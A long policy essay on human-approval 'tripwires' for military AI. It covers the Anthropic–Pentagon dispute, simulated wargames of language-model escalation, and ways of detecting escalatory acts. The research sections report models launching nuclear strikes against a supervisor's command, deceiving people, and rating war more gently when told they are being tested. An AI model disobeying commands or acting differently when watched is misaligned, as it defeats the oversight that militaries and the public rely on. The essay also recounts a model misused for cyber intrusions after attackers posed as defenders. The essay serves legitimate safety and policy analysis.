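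Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. If each check took two minutes, the checks would take 400 hours a week, or ten people working full time. At ten minutes each, they would require 50 people. A country could spare that many people for decisions that matter, though targets don't arrive evenly and the reviewers would need training. But Ukraine is badly short of people. The article reports that front-line units have 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Those losses are a reason to move operators away from the front, which makes any approval depend on a longer communications link.

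Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone can destroy incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception. The article argues that in a mass drone attack, waiting for approvals could cause more civilian and military casualties than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules.

A drone that has to ask for approval can't do so if the enemy has jammed its link, and if it aborts by default, a cheap jammer can defeat an expensive attack. Ukrainian developers have partly avoided this problem with terminal guidance, in which an operator chooses a target before the link is jammed and the drone completes the last part of the flight alone. The operator's decision may be out of date by the time the drone arrives, but that is usually a small risk when the target is a tank in a field.

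Ukraine's experience therefore supports reducing human control only for some decisions. The article recommends supervised autonomy for fast, high-volume defence but keeping humans in the loop for slow, high-stakes decisions. Ukraine is also already in a full-scale war, so an extra strike on a Russian position rarely changes how Moscow sees the conflict. In a standoff between two nuclear powers that haven't yet fired at each other, one strike could completely change how the other side sees it.

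### What an enemy can learn

An opponent can study a fixed rule and predict its effects. Suppose a navy's patrol vessels always withdraw if they lose contact with shore for two minutes. A neighbouring state jams them a dozen times over a year, apparently as harassment, and times the response. It then jams them again and lands troops on a reef while the vessels are withdrawing. An opponent could also overwhelm the human approvers by sending 200 decoys that each set off the trigger, delaying the one request that matters.

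Hard-coded blocks may weaken deterrence, because an attacker is less likely to fear a response that has to wait for permission. If approval takes ten minutes and the attacker's missiles arrive in eight, the attacker might hope to destroy the launchers before anyone approves a launch. How much this matters depends on whether the force can survive a first attack. Missile submarines at sea can respond hours later, so a short delay weakens their deterrent effect only a little, and much less than it does for launchers at a known base within range of a neighbour's missiles.

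A military could make its defaults less predictable, for example by having some vessels hold position and others withdraw, or keep them secret. But secrecy would make a tripwire less reassuring to a rival. Governments can partly avoid this problem by announcing which actions need approval while keeping the hold times and defaults secret.

Commanders also object that a block takes away their discretion but leaves them with the responsibility. US rules of engagement give unit commanders a right and an obligation to defend their units. If a block stops a captain from firing and sailors die, the captain may have to answer for a decision that a programmer made years earlier. Santoro's view of accountability would help, since it extends responsibility to the people who designed the system.

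An emergency override would help more. The captain could break the block, and the system would record it for a later inquiry. The override keeps software from acting alone but removes any check on the captain. That is acceptable for self-defence, but it would defeat the purpose of requiring a minister's approval before a first strike on another country's territory.

### Exemptions for defence

Exempting defence against incoming munitions answers much of the argument about speed. Directive 3000.09 and the proposed five-second minimum both make such exceptions. In most of these cases the target is an object in flight, and shooting it down is unlikely to widen a war.

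An exemption for defence can expand to cover almost anything. A navy might first exempt shooting down a missile in flight. Its commanders could then point out that it is safer to destroy the missile on its launcher, just before it fires. The launcher depends on a radar, so the radar becomes a defensive target too. By then the exemption covers the strike that the frigate's captain was considering, which the tripwire was meant to block.

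A narrow definition would slow this down by limiting the exemption to objects already in flight and heading for the force or for people it protects, whatever the commander's purpose. Even this would be hard to apply to Golden Dome, because sensors may not be able to tell where a missile is going in its first 90 seconds, and some launches are tests or carry satellites. An interceptor fired that early might destroy a nuclear weapon aimed at an American city, or it might shoot down a Chinese rocket that threatened nobody. Waiting long enough to be sure would give up the advantage of early interception. No exemption can remove the choice between firing early and waiting, so the officials who approve such a system would have to make it in advance, much as Santoro recommends.

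### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms for this work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most other restrictions but kept those two. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations and quotes both sides.

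On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the guardrails they need don't exist yet. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

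The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the department formally did on 3 March. Michael argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation, and that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

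Michael later said this phrase referred to a December 2025 meeting. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Under that arrangement, a private company would have had to approve a military action. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

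In May, Michael told senators that Anthropic's terms ruled out uses the department wanted to develop, such as battlefield management and directing interceptions. These restrictions are broader than the two limits Amodei described, perhaps because Michael was referring to the older terms or because the department interpreted the two limits broadly. Michael also said that Anthropic had seemed unreliable because it questioned the use of its software in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he did not object to the use of the software in what appears to be the same episode.

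The court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and that the company couldn't enforce them technically, see how the department used the model, or shut it down after delivery. The limits were therefore not a tripwire. A refusal that a company trains into a model is closer to one, because it can stop an action. But a commander who needs the action has nobody to ask for approval. A military has good reason to dislike that kind of limit even if it wants tripwires of its own.

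### Who should set the limit

A supplier usually doesn't know what is happening in an operation, and voters can't remove it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold critical technology or set conditions on its use creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Suppliers do know a lot about how their models fail. In an email to the department, Amodei based his proposed guardrails on that knowledge and said he wasn't second-guessing the department's expertise in operations.

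The department has the operational knowledge and would have to run any tripwire, but it can waive its own rules, as Directive 3000.09 allows. Its demand for "any lawful use" leaves the outer limit to the law, so Congress has the strongest claim to set it. A statute would also apply to every supplier. So far Congress has enacted only a statement of policy on nuclear weapons.

The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Amodei and the California court both accepted that the department may choose its contractors. The two sides still dispute whether a supplier can limit how its products are used without the government punishing it. The government hasn't been consistent. The Cipher Brief describes news reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, overruled the Pentagon's designation for Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency. The revised contract reportedly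 dropped the "any lawful use" language and restricted the use of Anthropic's tools on Americans' data.

### Where the case stands

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also ruled that the company didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252 of the defence code, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The court issued a permanent injunction.

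On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person". The majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't reach the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges accepted the department's concern that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and didn't require any bad motive. The dissenting judge thought the act required malicious intent.

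On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse expected the full court to take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

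The second designation remains in force until a court or the department changes it, and the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Neither ruling decides who may set technical limits on military AI. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government might now use the act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. If it does, suppliers will probably be less willing to build limits into what they sell to the military, and any tripwire will have to come from the department or Congress.

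## Do AI models escalate in simulated crises?

A tripwire is worth having only if the software it restrains would otherwise take or recommend escalatory actions. No language model is publicly known to have started a real military crisis, so the evidence comes from simulations in which models play governments or answer questions about invented conflicts. Models often escalate in these studies, but how often depends heavily on the model, its instructions and the rules of the game.

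### The first wargames

Much of this research builds on a wargame by Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one language model ran eight countries, each with its own history and goals, for 14 simulated days. The game opened with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day the model chose the countries' actions from a list of 27, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, and ran each simulation ten times.

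Elbaum and Panter (2025) later rebuilt the game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, their paper, describes a scoring scale that runs from −2 for acts such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. One nuclear attack therefore cancels out 30 peace initiatives, so a few rare acts can dominate a country's score.

All five models escalated early in the game. They tended to build up arms, and they sometimes escalated suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was also the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly. This suggests that ordinary safety training reduces escalation, but the evidence is weak because only one model went without it.

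A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues is more directly relevant to tripwires. They put 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, in simulated settings where catastrophic actions were possible. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the models took such actions and deceived people without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's command, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk.

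If models disobey commands like "never strike without my approval", even rarely, then writing such a command into a model's instructions cannot guarantee that the model will wait for approval. The agents could disobey because the simulation carried out whatever they chose, which a gate outside the AI would not do.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. Twelve games had a deadline in the scenario, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

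On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then secretly chose an action from 30 options described in words. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Payne's numerical scale, which the models didn't see, ran from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), with 0 for a return to the starting line and 450 as the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons.

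At least one side crossed the 450 line in 95 percent of games, and 76 percent of games reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action a model chose was the return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

Claude crossed the 450 line in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 crossed it in only 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne suspects that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but not reluctant enough to accept certain defeat. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training methods. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which could explain part of the difference. Testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have made it look much safer than it was.

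Escalation also depended on the opposing model, which a government cannot choose. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played an alliance crisis for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In a different scenario between two copies of Claude, one chose an expanded nuclear campaign on turn 5, and the game was over by turn 7.

The paper reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of scenarios, but King's College London, Payne's university, announced that they threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent. Payne told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models use battlefield nuclear weapons "routinely". However, the paper seems to count any action above 450 as nuclear use, and the highest rungs include threats that fire nothing. A model that jumped from a conventional attack to a strategic threat at 850 would apparently count as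 having used a nuclear weapon. The true rate of use may therefore be somewhat lower than 95 percent, though probably still high.

The paper also reports accidents in 86 percent of games, which the simulator caused. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the simulator had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, mistakenly takes the accidents to mean that the models chose more force than their own reasoning supported. The same rule produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose the third war itself.

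### How much the rules explain

Payne's rules favoured escalation. After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Escalation had a downside, since nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides. But a player who made a concession usually lost ground, and the rules offered no settlement that both sides could count as a success. A model that didn't know the formula could still have noticed after a few turns that the side escalating more was winning. The unused concessions are therefore weak evidence of what the same models would advise in a crisis that a concession could end.

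Wargame designers League and Dawson (2026) got very different results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third version, they gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

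League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may cause escalation more than any disposition in the model. The rival explanation, from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that models learn from writing about nuclear strategy that discusses coercion much more than de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which may account for some of the difference from Payne's results.

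Their result is less reassuring for military use than it first appears. Staff officers nearly always plan towards an objective a commander has set, so their work resembles the third version more than the two peaceful ones. GPT-5.2 behaved worst when it faced deadlines, which are also normal in military planning.

Comparing models with people could help show whether the models or the game's rules cause escalation. Payne's tournament had no human players, but he cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The scenario's framing also strongly affected the models' behaviour, and they failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. If people and models faced the same crisis, the rules alone can't explain the gap. But those models are more than two years old, and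 no comparable test of current ones seems to exist. Experts in a wargame are also an imperfect standard because, as League and Dawson point out, games push human players towards action more than reality does.

### Two simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, think the alarm is premature. They reran the neutral scenario from the 2024 wargame with two changes that require no technical training.

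The first was to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, whereas at a high temperature it sometimes picks unlikely words, which in a wargame can mean unlikely actions.

The second approach added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition summarised research on escalation, including the point that adversaries may misread actions. Two others told the model to write private thoughts, one on how to pursue its objectives while reducing the chance of unwanted reactions and the other on strategies for de-escalation. Each version was run ten times.

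| Version | Average escalation score per country | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Reflection on objectives and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Telling the model about escalation had little effect, but making it write about de-escalation before acting cut violent escalation by more than 80 percent, as did using the lowest temperature. Countries still escalated over the 14 days, though the final day's score was about 40 percent lower than the baseline's.

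The de-escalation prompt also reduced nuclear attacks from 0.08 per country per game, or about six attacks over ten games, to zero. This is encouraging, but ten games are too few to rule out a serious remaining risk. A model that launched nuclear attacks in one game out of four would still have about a 6 percent chance of launching none in ten games.

All of these results come from one small model, Mistral-7B. Elbaum and Panter chose it as a hard test because it had little safety training, and they expect better results from more sophisticated models. Other evidence makes that expectation less certain. Payne's models had to assess the risk of miscalculation and justify their choices on every turn, which is close to the reflection that cut Mistral's score by 28 percent, and they still escalated. However, they were not told to think about de-escalation, which was the prompt that worked best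 on Mistral. Models can also behave differently from one another at low temperature. Jensen and colleagues tested seven models at temperature zero on 400 geopolitical scenarios, and Llama 3.1 8B still escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Elbaum and Panter also concede that the game doesn't measure whether a country achieved its goals. A model that let an invader take half its country's territory could get an excellent score. A military would want to know how much of the reduction came from avoiding reckless acts and how much from giving up.

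### What newer models do

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench*, published on 3 December 2026, describes the largest test so far, a benchmark the company built with CSIS. Scale AI supplies AI to the US military. Eight frontier models gave about 380,000 responses to questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios. When asked how far to escalate, with options ranging from no action to nuclear use, some models recommended a nuclear option about 23 percent of the time and others 8 percent.

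The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, they gave five identical answers for only 43 percent of prompts on average. This figure ranged from 25 percent for the least consistent model to 72 percent for the most consistent. An officer who asks only once may therefore get a recommendation that the model wouldn't give again.

Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Sentences that added pressure towards a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues, however, had found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two studies used different questions and models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to predict how a model will behave in an untested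 role.

Telling models that they are being tested seems to change their answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 ratings. Half the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

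Adding that sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 once it was added.

Models may behave better when the prompt indicates that they are being checked, in which case safety tests will make them look more peaceful than they are. But the sentence also mentions human values, and a model might reasonably treat that as a request to give them more weight. Chupilkin's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, relying on the test result is a problem because the operational prompt probably won't contain that sentence.

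### Strikes on civilian targets

Escalation scores also miss illegal choices of target. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose in 90 crisis simulations across three regions. All three models violated the laws of war by attacking civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini.

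The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall's measure of expected civilian casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test that covers only the opening moves of a crisis would not detect this increase.

Strikes on hospitals, dams and power stations may be easier for a tripwire to catch than escalation, because a military can list those sites and hold any strike on them for approval. The list would not catch a lawful strike that starts a war, such as one on a radar site.

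### What carries over to a real command staff

In most of these games, a model ran a whole country and the simulation carried out its choices. Real systems are used more narrowly. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a US planning project that uses language models to draft plans and orders and to wargame the options, with human oversight. Elbaum and Panter describe a hypothetical staff officer at US European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks a model for ways to deter an attack. If the model suggests a strike on a supply depot, the officer can delete the suggestion, whereas the 2024 wargame would have counted it as an attack.

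The rates from these games therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI would escalate a real crisis. The menus of actions can also distort the rates, because a model that would have asked for more intelligence or proposed a phone call has to pick something else if neither is listed. Scale AI recommends checking whether the options leave out answers that a model would otherwise give. The stakes are also fictional, so a model may treat a nuclear strike as just a move in a game. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Jacobs quotes, raises the possibility that models don't understand stakes as people do, in which case they might treat a real crisis the same way.

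Some differences suggest that the danger is greater in practice. Militaries use models that developers have adapted for defence work, such as Scale AI's Defense Llama, and public tests of ordinary models may not predict how these versions behave. Real operations also involve far more decisions than any of these experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software in a command network makes 2,000 recommendations a day during a crisis and one in 1,000 is dangerously escalatory. Staff would receive two of those a day. If better prompting removed 80 percent of them, staff would still receive one every two or three days.

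The findings about variation probably apply to real crises better than the escalation rates do. Models differed from each other in nearly every study, and small changes in instructions or circumstances often changed their behaviour a great deal. There is no obvious reason a model would be more consistent in a real headquarters. This unpredictability is the main argument for a block outside the model, and the argument would hold even if the average model were more cautious than the average general.

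### Restraint inside the model and outside it

Elbaum and Panter's measures require almost no resources, so a military that uses language models for planning should adopt something like them whether or not it builds a tripwire. The measures would also make a tripwire work better. If prompting removed 80 of every 100 violent proposals, an approver would have 20 to examine and more time for each.

The same sensitivity makes prompts a poor final safeguard. If 50 words can halve escalation, another 50 can probably raise it, and a commander under pressure might write them without realising the effect. League and Dawson did roughly that when they gave Red an objective. A software update or a new model could also change a prompt's effect. A gate outside the model holds a strike for approval whatever the prompt contained.

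A gate can't correct a list of options that leaves out a phone call or ranks it below a strike, so the model and the people reading its output have to keep the recommendations restrained. Tests should therefore use the actual prompts, with realistic objectives and deadlines, and repeat each question many times.

Building too much restraint into the model can also be a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, partly because its opponents came to predict that it would back down. Payne's rules exaggerated this disadvantage, but a commander would still worry about an adviser that always recommends caution, and might switch to a less cautious one. If the gate is outside the model, the model can present forceful options fully without being able to carry them out.

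## Can a machine recognise an escalatory action?

A gate outside the model can hold a strike only if its trigger distinguishes that strike from the system's other proposals. This is easy for a nuclear launch but much harder for most other escalatory acts, because whether an act escalates a conflict depends on how the other side interprets it, and the trigger has data from only one side.

### Thresholds in the other side's mind

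*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, argues that the thresholds that make an act escalatory exist only in the participants' minds, so more violence isn't always escalation. For example, after Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War, neither side saw the Allies' use of gas in reply as much of a further step.

An act can also be escalatory even if its physical effects are unremarkable. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners sent Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missile suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. During the same conflict, Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters because it considered them highly escalatory, though US commanders saw little difference between dropping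 a bomb from an F-117 and dropping it from an F-16. A program with perfect data on the missile, the target and the likely damage could still have found no reason to stop the Tomahawk strike.

Even in hindsight, it isn't always clear where a threshold was. In late 1950, China entered the Korean War as UN forces advanced towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border. Historians long assumed that this advance had provoked Beijing. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, later research in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas, far to the south. China had tried to warn Washington, but too subtly, and didn't realise that the warning had failed.

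Better intelligence would only partly help a tripwire forecast how another government will react to an act. Often that government hasn't decided how it would see the act until it occurs, so there is no settled view to discover beforehand. US analysts, for example, can't predict with certainty how their own government would respond to an attack on its satellites.

Public statements are also unreliable evidence of a government's thresholds. A government may exaggerate a threshold to deter an opponent, or hide one because it reveals a weakness. In the 1980s, for example, Soviet leaders could hardly have said publicly that a conventional war might leave the Soviet Union exposed to a nuclear first strike, although an American academic could warn of it.

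### Kahn's ladder

The best-known ranking of escalatory acts is the 44-rung ladder in *On Escalation* (1965), by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. It runs from what Prospect describes as diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations to all-out nuclear war. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the Cuban missile crisis, which had terrified everyone, seemed to reach only rung 9.

A programmer could turn Kahn's escalation ladder into a tripwire by assigning each proposed action a rung and holding anything at rung 9 or above for human approval. Kahn had a more modest use in mind. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, he calls the ladder a methodological device that lists a strategist's options. He adds that a low-level crisis can lead to all-out war by many paths, none of them inevitable.

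The ladder would also make a poor trigger for other reasons. It assumes a single order of severity, but *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study, asks whether the first conventional bombardment of a city is worse than the first gas attack on a military target, and governments could disagree. More than half of the rungs involve nuclear weapons and few involve purely conventional force, so the ladder has the least detail on the actions an AI tripwire would most often have to assess. Climbing a ladder also takes deliberate effort, whereas states often escalate without meaning to. The study instead compares escalation to crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

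Kahn identified one line that a machine can use, the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them. He thought no other limit in war was "so clear, so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion". An outside observer might still mistake a very large conventional explosion for a small nuclear one. A gate on a state's own launcher avoids this problem because it only has to check which warhead the missile carries.

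### Conventional attacks on shared systems

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that ordinary land, naval and air operations could have pushed a conventional war in 1980s Europe towards nuclear use without an accident or a decision to escalate. NATO aircraft would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars to protect themselves, and NATO navies would have hunted Soviet submarines in the Arctic, including some that carried nuclear missiles. These operations could have damaged Moscow's early warning and reduced its ability to retaliate, and Soviet leaders might have considered using their nuclear weapons before they lost them.

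Since then, conventional and nuclear forces have come to share more of their satellites, radars and communications. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, calls an attack on such a shared system "incidental" if the attacker only wants to weaken the other side's conventional operations but weakens its nuclear operations as well. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gives an example that goes as follows:

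1. Russia fires conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe, and US missile defences intercept many of them.
2. US early-warning satellites help to guide those defences, so Russia attacks the early-warning system.
3. The same system would detect a nuclear attack on the United States.
4. Washington concludes that Russia is clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike.

Even if Washington understood the attack correctly, it might still escalate. US strategy aims to limit the damage from a nuclear war, partly by finding mobile missiles and intercepting warheads, and this depends on the sensors under attack. Leaders could fear losing that ability before the war turned nuclear. US strikes on Chinese or Russian shared systems could also look to Beijing or Moscow like the start of an attempt to disarm them. If the target then dispersed its mobile missiles for safety, Washington might see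 that as a threat. In all these cases, Acton thinks nuclear threats, or conventional strikes deep inside the other country, are more likely than nuclear use.

These cases are a little more encouraging for designers than the Tomahawks in Bosnia. Whether a radar also gives warning of nuclear attack is a fact that intelligence staff can record on a list for a machine to check, whereas Moscow's reaction has to be guessed. The list would have gaps, because outsiders know less about the Chinese and Russian systems than about the American one.

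### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger can respond to the weapon, the target, the place, the predicted effect on the other side, or the rate of activity. Apart from Bosnia and Korea, the cases in this table are hypothetical.

| Trigger and sample rule | Catches | Misses | Wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapon:** hold every cruise missile | The first Tomahawk strike in Bosnia | A cyber intrusion into an early-warning network | A cruise missile in a war where both sides fire dozens a day |
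| **Target:** hold any attack on a listed nuclear or early-warning system | A missile strike on a dual-use early-warning satellite | A strike on an air-defence radar that nobody knew also served nuclear forces | A strike on a listed radar that the enemy has converted to purely conventional use |
| **Place:** hold anything that crosses the border | A surveillance drone straying into the neighbour's airspace | The strike on the satellite, because borders don't extend into orbit | A rescue helicopter that crosses with the neighbour's permission |
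| **Predicted effect:** hold whatever a model expects the other government to find alarming | Moving bombers within range of a rival's capital during a coup there | Crossing the 38th parallel in 1950, if the model assumes the limit is the Yalu | A noisy annual exercise that the rival has learned to ignore |
| **Rate:** hold everything after 100 actions in an hour against one opponent | A rapid series of harmless-looking scans and logins on a rival's network | The same series spread over three months | A warship's interceptions during a mass drone attack |

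The missile strike on the satellite is close to an ideal case for a target trigger, because there are few such satellites, their orbits are known, and destroying one is never routine. But jamming the satellite's signal or breaking into its ground station could blind the United States just as effectively without targeting the satellite itself. The list would therefore have to cover the whole warning system, including ground stations and data links.

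Cyber intrusions are the hardest of these cases. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an operation in which state-linked attackers had used its model against about thirty organisations. According to Oktenli's Modern War Institute article, the model did most of the work, including reconnaissance, finding vulnerabilities, breaking in and collecting passwords, while humans intervened at only a handful of points. The attackers had presented the operation to the model as an authorised defensive exercise. Most of the steps would look ordinary to a check that examined them one at a time.

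Military cyber intrusions are harder to classify because the same access can be used for spying or sabotage. The first scan, the stolen password and the hidden program may be identical in both cases. Only the operator's plans differ, and neither the tripwire nor the victim can see them. An intruder who only wanted to read messages on a shared early-warning network could therefore cause the kind of misreading that Acton describes.

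A rate trigger would catch an AI agent that escalates quickly but not one that escalates slowly. In the Second World War, the US submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from almost nothing until it had destroyed the Japanese economy, but *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that no single action changed the terms of the war. A running total of ships sunk would have shown the growth, but someone would have had to decide which total was significant. The escalation metric that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published has the same weakness on a larger scale.

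Designers could combine the five triggers and hold an action if any one of them flags it. This would miss fewer escalatory actions but raise more false alarms. If each trigger wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions and their errors are independent, the combination wrongly flags about 4.9 percent (1 − 0.99⁵).

The historical cases also suggest a simple rule that doesn't require predicting anyone's reaction. The system holds any action that is the first of its kind in the conflict. Software can check a log of past operations to see whether a proposed action would be the first use of a weapon type, the first strike on a category of target or the first action in a new area. This rule would have caught the Tomahawks and NATO's extension of air-defence attacks into western Bosnia, which the Serbs saw as a deliberate escalation although NATO extended the attacks only because it had received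 more aircraft. But the rule depends on how finely the log categorises actions. If all radars share one category, the first strike on an early-warning radar could go through as the campaign's fortieth strike on a radar. The rule would also hold almost every action on the first day of a war, when nearly everything is new.

None of these triggers covers political escalation, such as a demand for the enemy's unconditional surrender. A speech making such a demand doesn't pass through a weapons gate, but it can change how the other side interprets every strike that follows.

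### Limits that militaries already apply

Militaries have used simpler triggers for decades without calling them that. When the United States bombed North Vietnam, it restricted the campaign partly to avoid drawing in China or the Soviet Union. Pilots needed permission from officials in Washington to strike in zones around Hanoi and Haiphong and in a strip along the Chinese border. Because the trigger was the target's location, the rule required only maps and written orders.

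US rules of engagement let a unit defend itself against a hostile act, such as incoming fire, or against hostile intent, the threat of imminent force. Sensors can usually detect incoming fire. Identifying hostile intent requires judging what someone else is about to do, and mistaken shootings often result from misjudging it. Recognising escalation is harder still, because it requires judging how someone else will see one's own act.

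Limits on expected civilian deaths are the closest existing model for a numerical trigger. US targeting staff have long estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, and referred it to a more senior commander if the estimate exceeded a set number. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. The limits have varied between campaigns.

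In a simplified example with invented figures, a bomb would affect 600 square metres of an apartment block and kill half the people in that area. The block holds about 20 people per 1,000 square metres at night and 5 during the day. The estimate is 0.6 × 20 × 0.5 = 6 deaths at night and 0.6 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.5 during the day. If the limit is 5 deaths, only the night strike goes to a higher commander.

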